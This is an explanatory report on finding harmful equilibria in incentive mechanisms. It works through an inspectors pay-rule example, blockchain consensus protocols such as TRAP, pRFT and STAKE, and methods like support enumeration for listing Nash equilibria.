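# Finding and preventing harmful equilibria in incentive mechanisms

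## Incentive mechanisms and why one good equilibrium is not enough

An incentive mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions into payments or other outcomes. A designer chooses the rules to get a certain result from self-interested people. Examples include auctions, voting procedures, bonus schemes and the reward rules of a blockchain. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies them, goes back to work Leonid Hurwicz published in 1960. Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Hurwicz described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages, which can contain private information and can be false, and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every combination of messages.

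Designers cannot see everything participants know or do, so they use incentive mechanisms to make self-interest lead to the behaviour they want. But the same rules can usually support several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which defeat the purpose of the rules.

### Two inspectors

A factory wants to know which of its products are faulty but has no cheap way to find out itself. It has two inspectors report separately on each item, and pays each of them 10 if their reports agree and nothing if they differ. For an inspector, the effort of checking an item is equivalent to losing 1 in pay, and checking always reveals whether the item is faulty. Both inspectors know that 20% of all items are faulty.

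Game theory describes such a situation by its players, their strategies and their payoffs. A strategy is a plan for what a player does in every situation the player can observe. A payoff is what a combination of strategies is worth to a player, here the money minus the cost of any checking. Each inspector has three strategies to consider: check the item and report truthfully, always say "fine" without looking, or always say "faulty" without looking. The table gives an inspector's average payoff per item for playing the row's strategy when the other inspector plays the column's strategy.

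| | Other checks and reports truly | Other always says "fine" | Other always says "faulty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and report truly | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Always say "fine" | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Always say "faulty" | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Each entry is an inspector's average payment minus any cost of checking. If both inspectors check, they see the same thing and always agree, so each earns 10 and keeps 9 after spending 1 on checking. If one checks and the other always says "fine", their reports agree on the 80% of items that are fine. Each then earns 8 on average, which leaves the checker with 7 and the other inspector with 8. Against someone who always says "faulty", the checker agrees on only 20% of items, earns 2 on average and keeps 1.

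A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In the table it is the largest number in a column. Against an honest colleague the best response is to check (9 beats 8 and 2). Against a colleague who always says "fine" it is to say "fine", and against one who always says "faulty" it is to say "faulty". A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing alone. For two players with strategies s and t and payoffs u1 and u2, this means that u1(s, t) ≥ u1(s′, t) for every alternative s′, and u2(s, t) ≥ u2(s, t′) for every alternative t′. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) gives a useful test, which is whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment. In an equilibrium, none would.

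All three matching pairs in the table pass that test. Two honest inspectors form the intended equilibrium, the one the factory had in mind. Two inspectors who always say "fine" form another equilibrium, and two who always say "faulty" form a third. Both of these are harmful equilibria, because the factory pays 20 per item, as it would for honest work, and learns nothing. They are also uninformative equilibria, in which everyone gives the same report whatever they observed. Worse, each inspector earns 10 in these equilibria and only 9 in the honest one, because inspectors who don't check save the cost of checking, which the factory meant to cover.

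Players can also use a mixed strategy, choosing at random among strategies. Holt and Roth give the example of an inspector who audits at random. Mixed strategies add equilibria beyond those in the table. The table also leaves out some pure strategies. For example, two inspectors who both check and both report the opposite of what they found would agree as often as two honest ones. The three matching pairs in the table are enough to show the problem.

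Equilibria of the same game can differ in value, as was clear from the start. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. He also noted that all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs in two-person games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but that this need not hold in general. Most incentive mechanisms are not two-person games of this kind, so their equilibria may give different payoffs.

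The inspectors also don't have to conspire for a bad equilibrium to last. Holt and Roth list several ways to interpret an equilibrium, and two of them explain why. An equilibrium can be the point where people settle after adjusting to one another step by step. It can also be an agreement, even an unspoken one, that needs no outside enforcement because each party wants to keep it as long as the others do. If an inspector joins a team that always says "fine" and starts checking conscientiously, their payoff falls from 10 to 7.

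### Private information

An inspector who has checked an item knows something that the factory does not. John Harsanyi extended Nash's definition to games with this kind of private information. A strategy becomes a rule that assigns an action to each thing a player might have observed. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a combination of these rules in which each player's action maximizes that player's expected payoff, given what the player observed and the rules the others follow. Suppose one player observes x and follows the rule s, while the other observes y and follows the rule t. The condition for the first player is E[u1(s(x), t(y)) | x] ≥ E[u1(r, t(y)) | x] for every observation x and every possible report r.

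Suppose an inspector has found a fault and believes that the colleague checks honestly. Reporting "faulty" is then certain to match the colleague's report and reporting "fine" is certain not to, so the truth is the best report. If the inspector has the same evidence but believes that the colleague always says "fine", the best report is "fine". That would be true whatever the check revealed, so it would have been better not to check at all.

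Designers have used the inspectors' pay rule, which researchers call Output Agreement, to collect judgements that have no answer key, such as labels for data. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies what happens when people form graded impressions but must report only "high" or "low". In its running example, each person's impression of an item is the item's quality plus personal noise, both drawn from a standard bell curve. The designer announces that any impression above 0.1 should count as "high". Someone whose impression is 0.11 ought to report "high", but the chance that a colleague's impression is also above 0.1 is only about 48%, so "low" is more likely to match the colleague's report. People just above the line therefore switch to "low", which moves the line up, say to 0.13. The same reasoning then applies to people just above 0.13,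 and over time everyone reports "low" about everything. The only cut-off that can hold in this example is exactly zero, and even there any small disturbance starts the same kind of slide. The result comes from a model and not from data on actual graders, but it shows that people can reach the useless equilibrium by small, individually sensible steps.

### Dominant strategies

A player in an equilibrium needs some idea of what the others will do, unless the player has a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the others do. The inspectors have no dominant strategy, because the best response changes from column to column.

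The standard example of a mechanism that does have one comes from Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, and concerns a project such as a bridge. Everyone reports what the bridge is worth to them. If the total exceeds the cost, the town builds it, and each person pays the cost minus the sum of what everybody else reported. Say the bridge costs 100 and three residents value it at 40, 40 and 30. With honest reports the total is 110, the town builds, and the first resident pays 100 − 70 = 30 for something worth 40. That resident's own report affects whether the town builds but never the price. Understating can only lose a bridge worth having, and overstating can only buy one at more than it is worth, so honesty is dominant. (The payments come to 30, 30 and 20, which leaves the town 20 short. That is the known weakness of the scheme.)

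Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, consider multiple equilibria much less worrying when a mechanism works through dominant strategies, but such a mechanism can still have a harmful equilibrium. Suppose all three residents report zero. The town does not build, and no resident can profitably change this alone, because with the others at zero the price of the bridge is the full 100. This is a harmful Nash equilibrium, since the town forgoes a bridge worth 110. There is good reason to doubt that anyone would play it, because each resident would do at least as well by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. But Maskin and Sjostrom also cite Cabrales and Ponti, who showed that gradual adjustment can lead players to the wrong equilibrium in mechanisms that rely on people discarding such inferior strategies.

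Dominant strategies help only if they are the behaviour the designer wants. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) describes a contract between a principal and workers in which the principal's preferred outcome is an equilibrium under a wide range of assumptions about what the workers know. But the contract also has an equilibrium in dominant strategies whose outcomes the principal did not intend.

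### Two different claims

A designer can claim that the wanted behaviour is an equilibrium of a mechanism, or that every equilibrium is acceptable. *Market tallies* (2026), a paper on trading rules, defines both standards. A mechanism weakly implements efficient trade if some equilibrium produces it in every situation, and fully implements it if an equilibrium exists in every situation and all of them produce it. The paper's trading rules illustrate the difference. They cancel all trade when the participants' reports form a combination that the rules reject. For some false combinations, no single trader can make the reports acceptable by changing one report. Everyone then gets zero whatever any one trader does, so these reports form an equilibrium with no trade.

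In this report, full implementation means that every equilibrium gives the wanted result. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this "weak" implementation and reserves "full" for mechanisms in which, in addition, every optimal outcome is an equilibrium.

Honest inspection is an equilibrium of the factory's pay rule, but not every equilibrium of that rule is acceptable. Maskin and Sjostrom give a starker case. A planner asks three or more people, who all know the facts, to report them, and ignores any single report that differs from the rest. Telling the truth is an equilibrium because nobody can change the outcome alone. For the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to tell the same lie. The mechanism therefore meets the usual standard of proof, which requires only that truth-telling be an equilibrium, but does nothing to prevent a shared lie.

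### Why designers prove the weaker claim

Part of the reason is the amount of work involved. To show that honest inspection is an equilibrium, the factory's analyst only has to compare 9 with 8 and with 2. To show that every equilibrium is acceptable, the analyst must check all nine pairs of strategies and every mixture of them. The difference is enormous in a mechanism with thousands of participants.

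The rest of the answer is the revelation principle, a theorem that much of mechanism design relies on. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, a designer can build a simpler mechanism that asks participants only for their private information, then does on their behalf what someone with that information would have done in that equilibrium. Lying to the new mechanism has the same effect as acting in the old one like someone with different information. No one gained by doing that in the old equilibrium, so no one gains by lying now. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium with the same outcome, and a designer looking for the best achievable result can search among these "direct" mechanisms alone.

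But the construction carries over only the chosen equilibrium, and the new mechanism may have bad equilibria that the old one lacked. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that replacing a mechanism with a direct one never leaves the designer worse off, in any setting, only if the designer judges every mechanism by its best equilibrium. The proof uses a game in which two people each know a private fact, 0 or 1, and must report it. Each loses 1 if exactly one of them lies, and nothing otherwise. So there is an honest equilibrium, which the designer prefers, and a lying one. Whitmeyer then adds a third message whose payoffs make it better than any lie, but worse than the truth once nobody lies, so only the honest equilibrium remains. No direct mechanism, which asks only for the private fact, can remove the lying equilibrium while keeping the honest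 one in this game. A designer who worries about the lying equilibrium would therefore do worse by using only direct mechanisms. Whitmeyer also shows that the problem largely goes away when the designer can use unlimited money payments, which is a demanding condition in practice.

### What a risk assessment needs

A mechanism that has a good equilibrium can still be unsafe. *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (Srivastava and Gujar, 2024) shows this for TRAP, a protocol by which a group of computers agrees on the contents of a shared ledger. TRAP offers a reward to members of a cheating coalition who hand over proof of the fraud, and its inventors showed that there is an equilibrium in which this keeps the ledger consistent. But when the protocol runs for many rounds, the coalition can agree to stop cooperating for good if any member betrays it. A traitor then gets a chance at one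 reward but loses the gains from cheating in all later rounds. Cheating in every round therefore becomes an equilibrium too, and the cheaters prefer it. The paper concludes that one secure equilibrium is not enough, and that analysts have to examine every equilibrium and judge the protocol by the worst.

Judging a mechanism by its worst equilibrium can also be too strict. *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* (2019) treats full implementation as design for the worst case. It analyzes how partners divide a business when they split up, and finds that some goals ruled out by this standard become attainable if the designer ignores equilibria that people are unlikely to play. Evaluators can therefore accept a mechanism that falls short of full implementation if they have a reason to discount its undesirable equilibria.

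People may avoid a harmful equilibrium if it pays less than honesty. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), the uninformative equilibrium survives, but everyone in it earns zero, less than they would earn by being truthful. The factory's inspectors, however, earn more by not looking. This is common in peer prediction, which pays people by comparing their reports. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, note that the unwanted equilibria often pay more than the truth. Instability might also make a harmful equilibrium less likely to last, but in Frongillo and colleagues' example the honest equilibrium is the unstable one. The factory's rule does badly on both pay and stability.

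Designers and reviewers should first write the mechanism down as a game, including the moves nobody intended. They should then list its equilibria and rate each harmful one by the damage it would do and the chance that players end up in it. Next, they should change the rules so that the worst ones disappear or lose their appeal. Finally, they should test whether someone with money or influence could push the participants into a remaining harmful equilibrium, and defend the mechanism against that.

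## Writing the mechanism down as a game

The factory's pay rule specifies only what two inspectors earn when their reports match. To find the equilibria, an analyst also needs to know who else has a stake in the reports, what an inspector can do besides checking and guessing, and whether the same two people will work together again. The analysis will miss any equilibrium that depends on something the analyst left out. The table lists these choices in a sensible order, with the answers used so far in the inspectors example.

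| Choice | Question | Inspectors example so far |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Who can affect the outcome and has a reason to? | The two inspectors |
| Actions | What can each player do, allowed or not? | Check and report truly, always say "fine", always say "faulty" |
| Knowledge | What does each player know when acting? | The fault rate, and an item's condition after checking it |
| Payoffs | What does each player gain or lose, inside and outside the mechanism? | 10 for a match, minus 1 for checking |
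| Repetition | Will the same players meet again? | No |
| Coalitions | Who can agree on a joint plan? | Nobody |
| Solution concept | Which definition of stable behaviour fits these answers? | Nash equilibrium |

### Players, actions and knowledge

The list of players should include people the rules don't mention. In the factory, that could be a production manager whose bonus depends on how many items ship. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, 2025) shows that analysts can miss such players when they study a blockchain protocol in isolation. Some payment contracts give one person until a deadline to claim money, after which somebody else can take it. The second person can pay miners, the operators who assemble transactions into blocks, to ignore the claim until the deadline passes. A model whose only players are the two parties to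 the contract leaves out this bribe.

An analyst also has to decide whether each player is rational, Byzantine or honest. A rational player follows its own payoff, a Byzantine player may do anything, even if it loses by it, and an honest player follows the rules even when it would benefit from cheating. A guarantee proved for one kind of player can fail for another. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) proves that a protocol built to survive the largest possible number of crashed computers cannot, in general, cope with even one rational player who gains from disagreement, unless the rules make it worthwhile to betray the cheats.

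The list of actions should cover everything players can do, including staying silent and telling different people different things. What they can do also depends on what they can see. Suppose each item carries a label showing whether the day shift or the night shift made it. If both inspectors report "fine" for day items and "faulty" for night items, their reports always match without either of them checking anything, and each earns 10. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is another harmful equilibrium. Any other feature that both inspectors can see without checking the item creates more of them.

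Beliefs also affect which strategy looks best. If one inspector believed that 5% of items were faulty instead of 20%, always saying "fine" would seem to pay 9.5 against an honest colleague, more than the 9 from checking. The economist Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for relying too heavily on shared knowledge of such facts, which real participants may lack. *An Economic Model of Consensus on Distributed Ledgers* (Halaburda, He and Li, 2021) assumes much less, since its rational computers cannot even put probabilities on what the Byzantine ones will do.

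### Payoffs, repetition and coalitions

Payoffs include gains and losses from outside the mechanism. Suppose the inspectors share in the shipping bonus, and each "fine" report earns its author an extra b. If the other inspector is honest, checking yields 9 + 0.8b and always saying "fine" yields 8 + b, so checking is better only if b is less than 5. An analyst who overlooked a bonus of 6 would wrongly list honest inspection as an equilibrium.

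Repetition matters because players can reward or punish each other's earlier behaviour. Results known as folk theorems show that if players care enough about the future, such incentives can sustain a very wide range of behaviour, much of which would not be an equilibrium if the game were played once.

Two honest inspectors would both gain by agreeing to stop checking, and a Nash equilibrium does not rule out such joint changes. If players can make such agreements, the analyst needs a stricter solution concept. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can all gain by deviating together, but Naderi and Gramoli (2026) point out in *STAKE* that no consensus protocol can meet this standard, because a large enough group can always block consensus. Designers of these protocols often aim instead for (k,t)-robustness, which requires that no group of up to k rational players gains by deviating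 together, even with the help of up to t Byzantine players, and that the Byzantine players cannot make the others worse off. With k = 1 and t = 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When players know little about one another, a dominant strategy is the safest solution to look for.

A wrong modelling choice sometimes shows up as a contradiction between two sound proofs. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong showed that computers can reach agreement even if 99% of them are adversaries. Other results rule out agreement when adversaries exceed one half, or one third if message delays are unpredictable. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2024) traces the conflict to how researchers modelled clients (the users who read the ledger), for example whether they are always online. More often there is no conflicting proof to reveal the mistake, so the analyst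 has to add a plausible player, action or round and see whether the list of equilibria changes.

### A fourth strategy for the inspectors

With a fourth strategy, checking and then reporting the opposite, the inspectors' table gives the following average payoffs for the inspector in the row.

| | Other checks and reports truly | Other always says "fine" | Other always says "faulty" | Other checks and reports the opposite |
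|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and report truly | 9 | 7 | 1 | −1 |
| Always say "fine" | 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Always say "faulty" | 2 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Check and report the opposite | −1 | 1 | 7 | 9 |

Two inspectors who both reverse their reports earn 9 each, the same as if both reported honestly. If one of them switches, the best alternative is to say "faulty" every time, which matches the colleague on the 80% of items that are fine and earns 8. Reversed reporting is therefore an equilibrium, which the three-strategy table could not show. It is the most damaging equilibrium so far for a factory that trusts its inspectors, because the factory scraps every good item and ships every faulty one.

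The new table covers every fixed strategy that depends only on the item's condition. An inspector who checks can respond to each of two findings with either of two reports, which makes four strategies, and an inspector who doesn't check has two more. Two of these six are pointless because checking and then giving the same report whatever the finding always pays exactly 1 less than giving that report without checking. An analyst can safely drop a strategy because it always pays less than another, but not because it seems odd.

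### TRAP and the lone betrayer

TRAP rewards colluders for betraying one another. Suppose 100 computers must all record the same block of transactions. Messages can arrive late and up to 33 computers may be Byzantine, so each computer accepts a block once it has 67 signatures. Now suppose 45 computers collude and sign two conflicting blocks, while network delays separate the 55 honest computers into groups of 27 and 28. The smaller group collects 27 + 45 = 72 signatures for one block, and the larger group collects 73 for the other. The ledger splits, and the colluders can spend the same money once on each side.

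*TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) divides the colluders into k rational and t Byzantine computers. It assumes the Byzantine ones give up their share of the total gain G, so each rational colluder receives G/k. With k = 25, t = 20 and G = 1,000, each rational colluder receives 40.

TRAP takes a deposit L from every computer and adds a stage before a block becomes final. In that stage, each computer broadcasts an encrypted message containing either the block it settled on or proof of fraud, meaning conflicting messages signed by the same colluder. Every computer then announces which encrypted messages it has received, and the senders release their keys only after that. By the time a colluder can see that others have betrayed the group, it is therefore too late to claim a reward. TRAP picks one betrayer at random and pays it a reward R. The betrayers who are not picked lose their deposits,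 and so do the other colluders whom the proof exposes. The reward equals t0 deposits, where t0 is the largest number of Byzantine computers the system can withstand (33 in the example), so the seized deposits always cover it.

Betrayers also stop supporting the split. In the example the smaller group has 72 signatures and needs 67, so six betrayers are enough to make the split fail and five are not. In general, with n computers, the number of betrayers m must exceed (k + t − n)/2 + t0. Each of them wins the reward with probability 1/m and otherwise loses the deposit, which gives an expected payoff of R/m − L(m − 1)/m. With a deposit of 10 the reward is 330, and six betrayers can expect 55 − 8.3 = 46.7 each, more than the 40 from colluding. The general condition for betrayal to pay is

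L/G > m / (k(t0 − m + 1)),

which comes to about 0.86% of the gain here.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli describe betrayal as strictly better than colluding for a player who knows that m − 1 others are betraying too. In *SNARE*, which adapts TRAP to a higher signature threshold, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh (2026) state explicitly that betrayal is the best response once m − 1 others betray. If a colluder betrays alone, the remaining colluders still collect 71 signatures, so the split succeeds. The betrayer gets neither the reward nor a share of the gain, and ends up with 0 instead of the 40 that colluding would have paid.

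Collusion by all the rational players is therefore also a Nash equilibrium of TRAP. It gives them a higher payoff than following the protocol, which Srivastava and Gujar value at 0. They prove that this equilibrium exists whenever k > 2 + t0 − t. With 100 computers, it exists whenever more than 35 collude. A larger reward would not remove this equilibrium, because a lone betrayer never collects the reward.

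In Srivastava and Gujar's detailed proof, the bad equilibrium exists even in a single round because a lone betrayer can't stop the split. The proof doesn't need the coalition's threat to stop cooperating for good after a betrayal. Repetition matters for smaller coalitions of 34 or 35, where one betrayer is enough to stop the split and collect the reward. With 15 rational and 20 Byzantine colluders, and the same deposit and gain as before, betrayal pays 330 once, while colluding pays about 67 in every round. If a player values each round at δ times the one before, endless collusion is worth 67/(1 − δ), which exceeds 330 once δ is above roughly 0.8. Patient players can therefore sustain collusion that would fail in a single round.

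In 2026 Gramoli and Zahra Naderi acknowledged that TRAP solves only the one-shot problem and does not carry over to a blockchain, where players learn from earlier rounds. Their new protocol, STAKE, divides the seized deposits among all the betrayers and suspends them from voting for a set number of rounds. They call betrayal a dominant strategy in STAKE, but the protocol still needs a minimum number of betrayers to guarantee that news of the attack reaches every honest computer. For 45 colluders out of 100, their formula again gives a minimum of six, so a reviewer should ask what a lone betrayer would earn in STAKE too.

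### Player types and the pRFT protocol

The rational players in TRAP want only one kind of failure, a split ledger. Srivastava and Gujar also consider failures in which the ledger stops growing, or keeps growing but never includes certain transactions. They sort rational players into four types by the failures that benefit them. In their payoff table, α is some positive amount.

| Player type | No new blocks | Censored transactions | Split ledger | Protocol works |
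|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | α | α | α | 0 |
| 2 | −α | α | α | 0 |
| 1 | −α | −α | α | 0 |
| 0 | −α | −α | −α | 0 |

In each round a player can follow the protocol, stay silent or sign two conflicting messages. The round's payoff is the expected value from the table, minus the deposit if there is proof that the player cheated. If a coalition includes several types, Srivastava and Gujar treat every member as the highest type present.

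The types matter once rational and Byzantine computers make up at least a third of the total, even if they are fewer than half. No protocol can then guarantee that the ledger keeps growing against players of type 3. For example, if a block needs signatures from 67 of 100 computers and only 55 are honest, the other 45 can stop new blocks by staying silent. No rule can fairly take a deposit for this, because a silent computer looks the same as one on a slow network.

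Against players of type 2, no protocol can prevent censorship. The coalition stays silent whenever an honest computer proposes a block. When one of its own members proposes, the coalition takes part as usual, but the block omits the unwanted transaction. If 45 of the 100 computers that take turns proposing are colluders, 45 rounds in every 100 still produce a block, so the ledger keeps growing without the transaction and there is no evidence against anyone.

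For players of type 1, Srivastava and Gujar designed a replacement for TRAP called pRFT (practical Rational Fault Tolerance), in which honest computers collect the evidence themselves. A leader proposes a block, the others vote on it, and each computer commits to the block that gathered enough votes. In the last stage, they all reveal the signatures they have collected. Honest computers can compare these to identify any computer that signed two conflicting messages. If more than t0 computers did so, the honest ones publish the proof, and the cheaters lose their deposits.

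pRFT assumes that fewer than a quarter of the computers are Byzantine. For 100 computers that makes t0 equal to 24 and raises the number of signatures a block needs to 76. A coalition would now need at least 52 members to supply two separate groups with 76 signatures each. The 45 colluders in the example reach only 72 and 73. As long as rational and Byzantine computers together are fewer than half, an attempted split cannot succeed. At best it leaves one agreed block, worth 0. It may also stall the round, which costs a type 1 player α, or cost the player its deposit. Honesty pays 0 and so does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other rational players do, which makes it a dominant strategy.

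Much of this result comes from the higher signature threshold, since colluders who cannot split the ledger gain nothing even before they lose a deposit. In return, pRFT tolerates fewer Byzantine computers than TRAP, and its guarantee fails if some rational players profit from delay or censorship, as someone who has bet on a fall in the currency's price might.

TRAP and pRFT also treat the loss of a deposit as automatic. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, model the loss as a transaction that the computers voting on blocks must include before it takes effect. In their game, players first register their willingness to attack in a public contract, which produces no evidence of cheating. If too few sign up by the deadline, nothing happens. If enough sign up to control the ledger, they finalize two conflicting blocks and keep the penalty transactions off the ledger until they have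 withdrawn their deposits. This attack is an equilibrium for any positive gain, however small compared with the deposits. Chung and Liu-Zhang ignore the possibility that an attack would lower the value of the attackers' own coins, and their coalition must be able to finalize blocks on its own. A coalition of less than half cannot do that in pRFT, so the attack does not contradict the pRFT proof, but it does show that deposits offer little protection if the assumption of an honest majority is wrong.

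### When the payoffs are guesses

These conclusions may depend on numbers that nobody knows, such as the gain from a split ledger or the cost of checking an item. An analyst can address this by varying the numbers and reporting where the set of equilibria changes.

Suppose checking costs an inspector c. Against an honest colleague, an inspector who checks and reports honestly earns 10 − c, and one who always says "fine" earns 8. Honest inspection is therefore an equilibrium as long as c is at most 2, and the same limit applies to reversed reporting. The pairs who never check are in equilibrium at any cost. If the cost stays at 1 and the fault rate varies, honest inspection is an equilibrium only while between 10% and 90% of items are faulty. At the original fault rate, the original list of equilibria therefore holds for any cost between 0.5 and 1.5, but at a cost of 1 it fails if the fault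 rate is 8%.

In TRAP, the size of the coalition matters more than the size of the payoffs. The ranges below are for 100 computers, with deposits that meet TRAP's condition.

| Colluding computers | Is collusion an equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Up to 33 | No, because a split is impossible |
| 34 or 35 | Not in a single round, but it can be if the game repeats |
| 36 to 49 | Yes, even in a single round and with any deposit |
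| 50 or more | Outside the range of TRAP's proof |

Misjudging the gain also weakens TRAP's guarantee. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli calculate that, when a single betrayer is enough to stop a split, TRAP can withstand 30 Byzantine computers out of 100 if all the deposits together equal the gain from a split. If the gain is three times as large as the deposits, it can withstand only 24. Designers can sometimes replace a guess about the gain with a known limit, for example by capping the value that a ledger finalizes in a given period, so that colluders cannot steal more than the cap.

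Some estimates matter far more than others. STAKE's deposits depend on p, the probability that an attacker cuts off part of the network. Where colluders can also use their gains as bribes, each computer's deposit must exceed p² times the funds it can spend. That is 0.01% of those funds at p = 0.01 and 1% at p = 0.1, so a tenfold error in p changes the required deposit a hundredfold. Avarikioti and colleagues report their result for contracts with deadlines as a range of safe bribes. If the deadline is 144 blocks away and 2% of mining power belongs to miners who always take whatever pays best at the moment, a claim is safe against bribed miners when the bribe is less than 36 times the fee attached to the claim.

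*Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (2024) describes a tool that automatically checks whether following a protocol is the most profitable course for its users. The tool proves its answer using the arithmetic of real numbers, so analysts can leave payoffs as symbols and test conditions on them. Its developers ran it on 15 examples, including blockchain protocols and board games.

The most reliable results don't depend on payoffs. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh consider 101 computers and require 81 signatures in one extra round of messages before a block becomes final. No coalition of up to 60 can then finalize two conflicting blocks, whatever its members want, even without deposits. But 21 silent computers can stop any block from becoming final, so whether the ledger keeps growing still depends on what those computers stand to gain.

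## Listing every equilibrium of a small game

The inspectors' first table has three equilibria in fixed strategies and four more in which the inspectors choose at random. A reviewer who judges the pay rule by its worst equilibrium needs to see all seven. When a game has two players with a few strategies each, some methods are certain to find every equilibrium, and they all use the same test.

### The test for a mixed strategy

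A mixed strategy is a best response if and only if every strategy it uses with positive probability is a best response. The payoff of a mix is the average of its parts' payoffs, so including any part with less than the highest payoff lowers the average below the highest. Suppose a colleague checks half the items and says "fine" about the rest without looking. Checking then gives a payoff of 8 and always saying "fine" gives 9, so any mix that includes some checking gives less than 9.

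Von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, writes the test as

x_i > 0 ⇒ (Ay)_i = max_k (Ay)_k,

where A is the player's payoff table, y is the other player's mix, x_i is the probability of strategy i, and (Ay)_i is what strategy i earns against y. The definition of an equilibrium compares a mix with infinitely many alternatives. The test replaces them with a few comparisons between fixed strategies.

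An inspector who mixes two strategies in equilibrium must earn the same from both. Whether the two earn the same depends only on the colleague's probabilities, so each inspector's equilibrium mix is the one that leaves the other inspector indifferent.

### Support enumeration

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of strategies it uses with positive probability. Support enumeration tests every possible pair of supports, one for each player, for an equilibrium. For each pair, the analyst solves the equations that make all the strategies in a player's support earn the same payoff and make each player's probabilities sum to 1. The analyst rejects the solution if any probability is negative or if a player could earn more from a strategy outside their support.

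In games without certain ties, discussed below, both supports in an equilibrium have the same size. That leaves 19 pairs of supports to try for the inspectors: nine where each player uses one strategy, nine where each uses two, and one where each uses all three.

In one equilibrium, both inspectors mix checking with always saying "fine". If the colleague checks with probability p, checking yields 9p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 2p and always saying "fine" yields 8p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 2p. These are equal at p = 3/4, where both yield 8.5. Always saying "faulty" would yield 1.5, so neither inspector can gain by deviating.

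If one inspector mixes checking with "fine" while the colleague mixes checking with "faulty", checking pays the inspector exactly 1 more than saying "fine" against either of the colleague's strategies, so no probabilities can make the two payoffs equal. If the colleague mixes "fine" and "faulty" instead, the payoffs are equal, at 2.5, when the colleague says "fine" with probability 1/4 and "faulty" with probability 3/4. But saying "faulty" would then pay the inspector 7.5, so the inspector would abandon the mix. All six pairs with two different two-strategy supports fail in one of these ways, three in each.

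For the last case, let a, b and c be the probabilities of checking, "fine" and "faulty". The equations are

9a + 7b + c = 8a + 10b = 2a + 10c, with a + b + c = 1,

and the only solution is a = 5/16, b = 1/4, c = 7/16. In all, seven of the 19 pairs pass. The inspectors use the same strategy in each of the seven equilibria.

| Check | Always "fine" | Always "faulty" | Payoff to each | Best payoff from an unused strategy |
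|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 9/16 | 0 | 7/16 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5/16 | 1/4 | 7/16 | 5 | (all in use) |

Some of the mixed equilibria give the factory partial information. When the inspectors mix checking with saying "fine" without checking, a report of "faulty" is always right, but one in 16 faulty items gets past both inspectors. When they mix "fine" and "faulty", nobody checks anything, and the two reports are as random as coin tosses.

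### Best-response polytopes

Support enumeration wastes effort on pairs that solve the equations but fail the final comparison. A geometric method builds the comparison in from the start. Take one inspector's probabilities of checking, "fine" and "faulty", and divide them by the highest payoff the colleague can get against that mix. Call the results x1, x2 and x3. After this rescaling, none of the colleague's strategies can earn more than 1:

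- 9x1 + 7x2 + x3 ≤ 1 (the colleague checks)
- 8x1 + 10x2 ≤ 1 (the colleague always says "fine")
- 2x1 + 10x3 ≤ 1 (the colleague always says "faulty")

These inequalities and x1, x2, x3 ≥ 0 enclose a solid with six flat faces, called the inspector's best-response polytope. The colleague's polytope has the same shape because the game is symmetric.

Each face has a label naming one of the game's six strategies, three for each inspector. The face x3 = 0 is labeled with the inspector's own "faulty", because the inspector never uses that strategy there. The face 2x1 + 10x3 = 1 is labeled with the colleague's "faulty", because that strategy is a best response for the colleague there. A pair of points, one from each solid, is an equilibrium when the points together carry all six labels, because every strategy is then either unused or a best response, as the test requires.

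A point with three labels lies at a corner, where three faces meet. The equilibrium mix of 3/4 checking and 1/4 "fine" becomes the corner (0.088, 0.029, 0). Its labels are the inspector's own "faulty", which is unused, and the colleague's checking and "fine", which are best responses. This corner forms an equilibrium with any corner of the colleague's solid that has the other three labels: the first inspector's checking and "fine" as best responses, and the colleague's "faulty" as unused. Exactly one corner has them, and it represents the same mix.

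Avis, Rosenberg and colleagues (2010), in *Enumeration of Nash equilibria for two-player games*, describe lrsnash, a program that works this way. It lists the corners of only one polytope and, for each corner, computes the matching part of the other. Avis and colleagues also tested a rival method and found that each method had strengths and weaknesses.

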